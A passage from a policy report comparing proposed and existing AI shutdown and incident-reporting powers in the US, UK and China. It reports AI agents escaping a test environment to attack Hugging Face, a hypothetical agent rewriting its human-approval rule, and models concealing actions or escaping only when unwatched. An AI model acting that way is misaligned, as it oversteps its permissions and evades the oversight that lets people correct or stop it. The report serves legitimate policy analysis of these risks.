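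Authorities seldom knew when they issued an order what they would accept for lifting it. Italy published its conditions twelve days after suspending ChatGPT. The US government negotiated with Anthropic in private, and the public learned the terms only when the restriction ended. Indonesia and Malaysia asked for effective safeguards without publishing a test for them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave Cruise a list of steps on the day of the suspension, which was easier because it had already written rules on what a permit holder must show. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) attributes the American problem to the lack of a standard process for evaluating the security risks of frontier models and of proportionate remedies when a problem is found. The DMV had such a process, and its existing rules let it choose among remedies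 ranging from a smaller fleet or a safety driver to a full suspension.

No court is known to have ruled on whether any of these four orders was lawful. The Anthropic, ChatGPT and Grok orders ended within about a month, faster than most courts decide a case, and companies that want their products available again have good reason to negotiate instead of suing. An authority can stretch an old law in an emergency and lift the order before a judge considers it, as the Commerce Department may have done in June. When officials next send such a letter, neither they nor the company will have a precedent to rely on.

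## Proposed shutdown powers in the United States and the United Kingdom

Two bills in Congress would replace these borrowed powers with a shutdown power written for AI. Members of the House of Representatives introduced both on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order one before an incident if a model presents a grave enough risk. Neither had become law by early December. British ministers could probably already stop an AI system under a general emergency power that dates from 2004, but it has no provisions on AI.

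### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing U.S. cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product containing one, give outsiders access to it through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

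The computing threshold is set as a price, so as computing gets cheaper, developers can use more of it before the bill applies. If cloud prices halve, they can use twice as much, whereas California's threshold stays at 10²⁶ operations. The bill probably wouldn't cover a company that only publishes a model's weights and doesn't host the model for anyone. The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter, and could use those updates to close such gaps.

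Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rule through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. CISA would have to consider requiring milder steps when an incident is a credible risk, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It would also publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. The rule is due after 90 days and the standards after 180, so companies might have to build the controls before they see the standards.

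The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds.

| Covered incident | Harm required? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No | A person could commit it as well as a machine |
| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | Economic damage could include lost business, which is hard to add up quickly |
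| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | No minimum level of seriousness |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No | The examples are serious, but the definition also covers trivial cases |

The examples of loss of control include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, altering safety restrictions without permission, subverting a shutdown mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own weights. The Secretary could therefore act before anyone was hurt, whereas in California loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. But a customer-service agent that learns to end calls early to improve its ratings is also pursuing a goal nobody intended. To avoid a shutdown order, its developer would have to rely on the requirement that orders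 be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

Before deciding, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify this, inspecting the site if necessary.

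A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The request would not suspend the order. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date and no conditions for lifting an order, two of the limits that Perez recommends for any such power.

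After notice and a hearing, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for general violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual covered revenue would owe that entire amount after 25 days. However, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a company's off switch failed during an emergency because of a software fault, the company could have a month to repair it without penalty.

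### A water-pump agent under the bill

Suppose a company earns $3 billion a year from a model and sells an agent that schedules pumps for 200 water utilities. One Monday the agent finds that waiting for human approval is slowing its work, so it rewrites the rule that requires approval. The water keeps flowing, nobody is hurt, and the company notices the change on Tuesday.

This is a loss-of-control incident, because the agent altered an operational rule without authorisation. The company has 15 days from Tuesday to report it. Homeland Security learns of it sooner only because one of the utilities calls CISA on Thursday. On Friday, after the two consultations, the Secretary orders the company to remove the agent's ability to edit rules at every utility.

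The company has until Sunday to ask for reconsideration. If it asks that day and hears nothing by the following Friday, the request counts as denied and the company can go to court. If it ignores the order for four days, it risks a penalty of up to $80 million. Even if it obeys and repairs the agent within a week, the Secretary does not have to lift the restriction or explain what evidence would be enough to lift it.

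The Secretary might instead have shut down the whole model, leaving 200 utilities to schedule pumps by hand. The bill would require CISA to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its general rule, but it does not repeat that requirement for individual orders. The test for an order covers the seriousness of the incident but not the harm the shutdown itself would do.

### The two incidents behind the bill

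*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack and to the June suspension of Anthropic's models, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". It is doubtful that the bill would have allowed the Secretary to issue an order in either case.

In June the government was concerned that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. Nobody had reported deaths or $100 million in damage. The model was doing what its users asked, so describing it as pursuing a goal of its own is a stretch. The June order addressed possible misuse, whereas the bill would let the Secretary respond to what a system has already done.

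The Hugging Face attack would qualify as both loss of control and concealment if it had not begun in a test. All four triggers exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym was still running. Lieu and Moran could resolve the ambiguity by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

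Some supporters also describe a broader power than the bill contains. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". CISA could require companies to take milder steps in response to a credible risk, but the Secretary could issue an emergency order only once an incident has occurred.

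### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, developed the FRONTIER Act from an earlier draft of nearly 300 pages, according to Policy Gradients, a think-tank newsletter. The sponsors updated their proposal in November. The provisions described here come from the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Under that text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines such a catastrophe almost exactly as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

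*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that everything in the bill "with actual teeth" depends on this high threshold. The threshold is high for the size of the harm but low for its likelihood and timing. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any "foreseeable and material" risk of such harm, and treats that risk as imminent if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this wording requires the risk to exist now, but the harm could be years away. If testers estimated a one in a thousand chance that a model would help somebody kill 100 people, the bill provides no figure for deciding whether that risk is material. A court might interpret "imminent" more strictly, but Congress could write a stricter definition into the bill.

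The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent for that. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to produce the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.

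A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding for each renewal. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger passed. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

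Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order had followed, except on constitutional claims. A federal district court in Washington would then decide whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, which is a more lenient test than deciding afresh whether the model was dangerous. A suspension as long as the one in June, which lasted 18 days, could begin and end without any judge examining the evidence, although Anthropic would have received written reasons and a list of conditions.

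The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other action based substantially on such a risk. This seems designed to prevent a repeat of the events of June, but a department could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a valuable technology from a rival country.

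The power would also cover development and internal use. With this power, Commerce could have ordered OpenAI in July to stop running its research prototype, if the Secretary had found that what the agents were doing posed a catastrophic risk. None of the suspensions already described could have required this. An order would also apply by default to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

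Officials would also learn of more incidents. The bill copies California's definition of a critical safety incident but drops the condition that loss of control must cause death or injury, so OpenAI would have had to report the July attack. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the pressure this puts on developers but points out that a developer can reduce the number of reported escapes either by training a model that does not try to escape or by training one that tries only when nobody is watching.

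The largest developers would also have to hire licensed independent auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A developer that doubts its own model's safety might keep quiet, but the auditor would have a reason to report the risk because it would lose its licence if it failed in its duties.

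In return, states could no longer impose their own rules on reporting, auditing or transparency for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office names the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as targets. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Carson's group, ARI, and many other organisations urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026).

Kelley reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add provisions on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and wanted a committee vote in September (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan still listed the bill in committee that month (*US HB9925*, 2026). Committee approval would not have guaranteed progress. Saxena found that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17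 (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Other American proposals

Moran had introduced a narrower bill in June. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would decide which models the bill covers and would have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The Kill Switch Act, which Moran also sponsors, would allow developers 15 days and require them to report to a different department.

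The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published the outline on November 19 and are still seeking comments on the forthcoming bill text. According to Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would create "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, provide due process for developers, and let states adopt stronger rules.

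In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, The Next Web reported, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The June order had targeted Anthropic, so the company had an obvious interest in requiring the Commerce Department to go through a judge. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

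Much of the public criticism concerned the draft's thresholds, which Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, gives as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) accused technology companies of dictating an acceptable body count. But California's law and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures, and the draft would let the government act when that many people are at risk, before anyone is hurt.

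The requirement to go to court first is the more important difference. It need not be slow, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But a judge who required the government to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not would refuse many justified orders. When a needless stop would do little harm, a much lower probability of catastrophe is enough to justify one. A court-first rule could work if Congress set a lower standard of proof for short suspensions.

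In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued over violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and asked the court for an injunction. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

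Newsom has since moved some way back towards it. He issued an executive order on AI in September 2026, and on November 18 the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes them as including baseline standards set by the state and an emergency shutdown power. The legislature would still have to pass them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, bars state rules on incident reporting but does not mention state shutdown orders. If Congress enacted that text first, California might keep the power to stop a model but lose the reports it would need to decide when to do so.

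| Proposal | Status | Trigger | Who decides | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Review after the order |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Review of final orders only, except for constitutional claims |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline | Serious and immediate danger | Not named in the announcement | Not specified in the announcement |
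| Anthropic's draft | Circulated in Congress | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Decides before the government can block a model |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | A violation that causes harm or imminently threatens public safety | A court, at the attorney general's request | Decides whether to grant an injunction |

### Emergency powers in Britain

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make emergency regulations, which are temporary rules that can do almost anything an act of Parliament can. The monarch makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them alone if going through the monarch would cause serious delay. Under the act, an emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Damage to human welfare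 includes deaths and disruption to energy, money, communications or health services.

If AI agents running in a British data centre were disabling hospital computer systems, ministers could make regulations ordering the data centre to disconnect the agents, provided the need was urgent and existing law was too slow or too weak. The event that causes a British emergency can also start abroad, for example with agents on an American server. An order against that server would be harder to enforce, and ministers might only be able to block its connections to the UK.

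The act limits the power more tightly than either American bill. The regulations must be proportionate and compatible with human rights law, and courts can strike them down. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even if approved, though ministers can make new ones. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months. A large developer might be more willing to risk that than a penalty of $20 million a day.

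The main weakness is that ministers can use the power only when an emergency has happened or is about to happen. They cannot use it at other times to make a developer build a shutdown control, name a contact who will answer at night, or hold drills. The act requires some organisations, such as councils, the emergency services and NHS bodies, to plan ahead, but not AI developers. Ministers would have to draft rules during the crisis for systems they might know little about. They did not use the power even in the COVID-19 pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate act instead.

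The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has therefore argued for emergency powers designed for AI. A proposed amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would supply some of what the 2004 act lacks. It covers data centres, provides for drills, and allows a challenge in the High Court. A power over data centres would let ministers stop a model through the company that runs the servers, even if the model's developer was abroad or refused to cooperate. It could also interrupt service to other customers in the same building, so it would need a way to single out particular machines.

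The amendment does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The government's original bill, introduced in November 2025, would bring larger data centres under cybersecurity regulation and let ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. Such a direction might be enough to stop an attack by AI agents, but it would be harder to justify for a malfunction that no hostile state or criminal had caused.

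### Arguments for and against a shutdown power

The best argument for a shutdown law is that governments will stop AI systems with or without one. In June the Commerce Department acted without published criteria, a hearing or an appeal, all of which a statute could have required. ARI adds that private auditors can never replace the government's authority to act when those auditors fail. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring developers to keep a working shutdown capability, though that is less contentious than letting a cabinet secretary decide when to use it.

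The most common objection to these powers is that their triggers are vague. Bureau of AI argues that the November proposals assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe without specifying what evidence would show one. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to apply any methods Commerce has published for assessing such risks before making a final order, but it does not require Commerce to publish any. Some vagueness is useful because a precise list of triggers would omit new kinds of failure. Vagueness is easier to accept in an order that lasts 45 days than in one with no end date. The Kill Switch Act therefore needs the most work, because it combines a very broad definition of loss of control with orders of unlimited length.

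A government could also use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. Both bills give the decision to a cabinet member, whom the President can dismiss. The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. An official could use this power against a newspaper or a political campaign. The Secretary would first have to find a covered incident, but a minor case of loss of control might qualify.

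The FRONTIER Act offers better protection. The Secretary would have to send Congress each order and its basis within three days and publish final orders. The remaining weakness is the period of up to 45 days without ordinary court review. Congress could let a judge examine a provisional order within a week while the order stays in force. This would not delay the government's response to a real emergency, and officials would know that a judge would soon review their evidence.

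Shutting down a widely used model would also hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident, though narrow orders reduce this harm. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model for certain users or purposes, so an order could spare hospitals while cutting off everyone else. The Kill Switch Act suggests moving customers to an earlier version, which many of Anthropic's customers could do in June because its older models stayed online. Switching would not help if the older version had the same fault. Requiring hospitals and water companies to keep their own fallbacks would do more to make a shutdown safe than any wording about proportionality, but neither bill does this.

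No order can reach every copy of a model whose weights are public, and a foreign developer may ignore American orders. These limits are a reason to act early. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a developer before it published a dangerous model's weights, whereas the Kill Switch Act would require an incident first, and by then thousands of people might have copies. The limits are less serious for models that a developer runs only on its own servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their most capable ones.

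An order may also fail because nobody has practised carrying it out. Bureau of AI asks whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures these proposals depend on. The Kill Switch Act would require the technical capability for a shutdown but no drills, and it would excuse technical defects that a company corrects within a month. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that this is too lenient, because the company overlooked a running version of the prototype's model family despite wanting to stop it and having full access to its own computers. A yearly drill, with an outside observer checking that every copy had stopped, could expose such mistakes before an emergency.

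## China's emergency response system and AI

China's National Emergency Response Plan (*国家突发事件总体应急预案*), issued jointly by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, requires government bodies that write emergency plans to rehearse them. Since February 2025, it has also required officials to watch for dangers from AI.

The plan mentions "AI security" only in a long list of things officials must monitor, which also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, unusual financial activity and data security, and does not make it one of its types of emergency. This is a smaller place for AI than *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The paper takes the plan as evidence that Chinese authorities now regard AI incidents as a potential source of catastrophe, comparable to natural disasters, cyberattacks and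 epidemics. It also cites a Politburo session in April 2025 at which President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

China's emergency plan covers four types of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies, and threats to public security such as terrorism. An AI failure therefore counts as an emergency only if its effects fall under one of these types. If AI agents attacked a power company, that would be a cybersecurity incident, which the plan classes as an accident. If somebody used AI to design a pathogen and it spread, that would be a public health emergency. The plan names no lead body for AI itself. The lead body depends on the type of emergency, so the central cyberspace office would coordinate the response to the attack and the National Health Commission the response to the outbreak.

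### The four phases of an emergency

China's Emergency Response Law divides an emergency into four phases. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, adopted a voluntary guide that applies much the same phases to generative AI services. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* summarises the guide's recommendations.

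| Phase | What the national plan requires of officials | What the TC260 guide recommends to AI providers |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Survey and register hazards, write emergency plans, hold regular drills | Write plans for each category and level of incident, form a response team, train it and run drills |
| Monitoring and early warning | Pool information from many fields and issue warnings in four colours, from blue up to red | Monitor the service and set up automatic alerts |
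| Response and rescue | Start a graded response, take command, inform the public | Assess, investigate and report the incident, then restore the service and test it |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Help victims, investigate causes and responsibility, rebuild | Review the response, repeat the exercises and improve the plan |

The national plan also requires the company or other organisation where an emergency occurs to act immediately to control it. The organisation must report truthfully to the local authorities, tell them what help it needs and keep them informed as the situation changes.

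The TC260 guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), severity depends partly on how important the affected service and its data are and how much business is lost. Providers should report the more serious incidents immediately and include the rest in routine reports.

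Two instructions in the national plan suit AI unusually well. An event that might grow into one of the two highest grades must be reported immediately, whatever its current grade. In an extreme event of low probability and high risk, officials should raise the response level decisively instead of waiting. OpenAI's on-call staff did the opposite on June 27, when they saw agents moving through the network and let the test continue.

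The chain of command suits AI less well because it follows geography. Counties normally lead the response to the lowest grade of emergency, cities to the next grade, and provinces to the top two. If a faulty model serves customers in every province, no local government is the obvious leader. The plan lets the central authorities set up a national command in such cases, but someone must first recognise that the scattered failures have one cause.

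After an emergency of the highest grade, the State Council sends an investigation team or the central authorities appoint a department to lead the inquiry. China's general system is stronger on this point than the EU's Code of Practice, which leaves root-cause analysis to the company, but it guarantees a central inquiry only for emergencies of that grade.

### Reporting within hours

Since November 1, 2025, companies in China have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one to four hours. China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025) explains that the rules, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, apply to foreign and Chinese companies that build or operate networks in the country. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that the main reporting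 duties already existed in laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The new rules add a common procedure and deadlines.

Incidents fall into four grades: general, relatively large, major and especially major. They must be reported if they are at least "relatively large". A leak of more than a million people's personal information is enough to reach that grade, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

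The CAC's draft grading guide of December 2023, *网络安全事件分级指南*, gives an idea of the top grade, though the final figures may differ. An incident would be especially major if, for instance:

- critical infrastructure stopped completely for six hours, or lost its main functions for twenty-four;
- more than 10 million people lost water, power, gas, heating or transport;
- the personal information of more than 100 million people leaked;
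- direct losses exceeded 100 million yuan, about $14 million.

The operator's reporting deadline depends on who runs the network and is the same for all three reportable grades. The grade can determine how fast officials pass the report on. The deadlines below come from China Law Library's translation of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

| Who runs the network | First report due | Who receives it | Next step |
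|---|---|---|---|
| Operators, where critical information infrastructure is affected | 1 hour | The responsible cybersecurity agency and the police | For the top two grades, national authorities hear within half an hour |
| Central government bodies and their affiliates | 2 hours | Their own cyberspace affairs office | For the top two grades, the CAC hears within an hour |
| Everyone else | 4 hours | The provincial cyberspace agency | The CAC hears within an hour |

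Zhang and colleagues compare China's rules with an EU code whose shortest deadline is two days. Chinese operators can meet short deadlines because the first report may be incomplete. It must identify the organisation and the systems, give the time and place of the incident, and describe the damage and the response so far. If the cause or likely course of events is still unclear, the operator has 24 hours to add the rest. The operator must submit a full analysis, including causes and liability, within 30 days of resolving the incident. Companies' contracts must also require outside security and maintenance suppliers to notify them of incidents.

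Late, false or incomplete reporting that causes significant harm brings heavier penalties, for the people responsible as well as the company. Other laws set the fines, which reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the worst cases under the amended Cybersecurity Law. An operator that took proper precautions, reported the incident and limited the damage may receive a reduced penalty or none. This is close to a safe harbour, and more than the White House has so far been able to offer American developers, but the CAC decides whether to grant it.

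### Which AI failures count

The rules define a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or data and adversely affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human action or a flaw in software, and the definition applies whether or not AI was involved.

Suppose an online retailer in Hangzhou lets an AI agent tidy its old files. The agent misreads the instruction and copies a database of two million customers to a public web address, where strangers download it. The leak is a cybersecurity incident even though nobody attacked the company. It passes the one-million threshold for a relatively large incident but is far below the draft's threshold for an especially major one. The retailer must tell Zhejiang province's cyberspace agency within four hours of learning of the leak, and can explain the agent's mistake the next day.

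In the hospital case, by contrast, the network works and the data is intact, but the triage system ranks septic patients too low. A lawyer could argue that the faulty update was a software defect that damaged the system, but the draft's examples for the top grade include hours of outage, leaked records, people without services and money lost, but not deaths. The hospitals would probably not have to report the failure under these rules, though health regulations might require it.

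An escape during testing could be reportable, since the rules don't exclude tests, but only if the damage reached the second-lowest grade. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents took four private code repositories, might well have fallen below that grade. China's deadlines are much shorter than New York's or California's, but its rules were written for hacking and outages. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a compliance guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, discusses them in the context of increasingly sophisticated cyber threats.

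### Powers to suspend a service

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, binding rules in force since August 2023, make the company responsible for acting first. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, delete it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a provider breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, officials can order it to correct the problem, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can also have a non-compliant foreign service blocked.

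China's Cybersecurity Law (*中华人民共和国网络安全法*), which the National People's Congress Standing Committee passed in 2016, has a chapter on monitoring, warning and emergency handling. If a company fails to stop banned content from spreading, officials can suspend its business, close its website or revoke its licence. With the State Council's approval, they can also restrict network communications in a particular region during a major public-security emergency. This could cut off everyone in the region, including a dangerous AI agent. Amendments adopted in October 2025 added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, but no shutdown power specific to AI.

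Under the national emergency plan, officials may also act before any harm occurs. Once a warning is in force, they may halt work, production, business or transport if necessary. They must do so "in accordance with law", so an order would probably need a basis in statute, and AI failures are not a listed type of emergency.

Officials can suspend a service under the Interim Measures on generative AI without a court's permission. The Measures set no maximum length for a suspension and no test for lifting it. A company can ask for an administrative review or sue, but neither normally puts the order on hold. The Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so officials could not use them to suspend a model still in internal testing.

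Companies often withdraw products before anyone orders them to. In July 2026 ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, two of China's most popular AI apps, prepared to disable their customised agents as new rules on humanlike AI took effect. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that users of both would lose access to related data or past conversations, and that Tencent's removal of a similar feature in June had led to protests over lost chat histories. The rules did not cover workplace assistants or customer-service bots, but disabling all the agents was presumably safer than determining which ones were covered.

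Regulators also moved quickly on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand a user and delete emails or core production data. According to Zhang and colleagues, central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. This approach works on published software, which no developer can recall, because it restricts the organisations that run it, but private users could keep running OpenClaw.

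Most enforcement still concerns content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September a national campaign had acted against more than 2,400 websites and apps for faked news, impersonation, violent or vulgar material, and harm to minors. Chinese officials therefore have far more practice than Western ones at getting AI services changed or removed, but there is little public record of them stopping a model that its developer could not control.

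### Checks before release

The same Interim Measures impose stricter duties before release than most of the laws described so far. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must file details of the algorithm with the authorities. In the EU, by contrast, most vendors of high-risk systems assess their own systems.

Under a national standard in force since November 2025, providers have to document their training data, labelling and monitoring plans, and test the model against 31 risks. These cover prohibited content, discrimination, unfair commercial conduct, violations of individual rights and unreliable service. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators can use it to judge an application. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET's translators doubt that the standard's stricter measures are enforceable,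 given the fierce competition among Chinese developers and the speed at which they release new models.

China had no national law devoted to AI by November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), though the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive one. Scholars have published their own drafts. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes one from a group at Nanjing University, a short "basic law" that would leave the specifics to later rules. In June the State Council issued a five-year plan to modernise the emergency system. Its aims are workplace safety, disaster relief and a shift towards prevention, according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026). China appears to have no national emergency plan specifically for AI.

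### The proposal for mandatory safety policies

Zhang and colleagues argue that China regulates model releases and incident reporting but has done too little to prepare for catastrophes while models are still in research and development. They propose that every frontier developer maintain a frontier safety policy, a written commitment to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches a given dangerous capability. For instance, a developer might promise to tighten security and withhold a model from the public once it can give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

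The proposal would add these requirements to the existing registration process. Before approval, the developer would have to show a policy that names several capability thresholds above its current model's level, with extra safeguards for each. It would also have to test the model for catastrophic risks, perhaps using evaluations the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already written. Regulators could set the thresholds or let the developer set them.

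Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and none has. In a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. The national standard's list of 31 risks also leaves out the worst dangers, although a February 2024 draft had told developers to pay attention to models that replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues see that draft as a precedent, but it is also a warning, because the committee considered these risks and then dropped them.

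Registration is poorly suited to fixing a gap in research and development, though, because it applies only when a company offers a service to the public. By then the model has been trained, tested and perhaps used inside the company for months. A developer that kept its most capable model for internal use would never have to register it. The thresholds for future models would help a developer that returns to the registry with each release, but a duty that began with a large training run would fit the argument better.

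The agents in the July attack escaped from ExploitGym, a test of a dangerous capability and the kind of evaluation the proposal would require. OpenAI already had a safety policy with thresholds for hacking ability. A Chinese rule that required more such tests without requiring secure places to run them could cause some of the emergencies it was meant to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies mainly serve the first two phases, prevention and monitoring. They compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. For the later phases, they suggest separate measures, such as cutting off public and internal access to a dangerous model, having data centres cut off the hardware an escaped model needs to spread, and holding "blameless" reviews in which staff can describe mistakes without fear of punishment. Those reviews would be hard to reconcile with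 existing rules, because engineers who expect to be held responsible will be careful about what they admit. The 30-day cybersecurity report must allocate liability, and under the national plan, investigation findings are a basis for holding people to account.

Mandatory policies are still worth having, because a developer that has decided in advance when to stop has less to argue about in a crisis. For the response itself, China would do better to write an emergency plan for AI. It could settle who takes charge when one model fails in twenty provinces, what evidence is enough to suspend it, and who must approve its restart. The national plan leaves such details to specialised plans, and the industry ministry (MIIT) produced one for data security in 2024, the *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, with its own four grades and chain of command.

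## Coordination between countries in an AI crisis

No organisation would have the authority to command the response if an AI model failed in twenty countries, as China's central government could if the model failed in twenty of its provinces. Treaties oblige governments to notify others of outbreaks of certain diseases and of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, but no treaty appears to do this for AI incidents. EU member states must alert one another to dangerous AI systems. Elsewhere, governments have a shared vocabulary, some political declarations and communication channels built for other purposes.

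### What exists today

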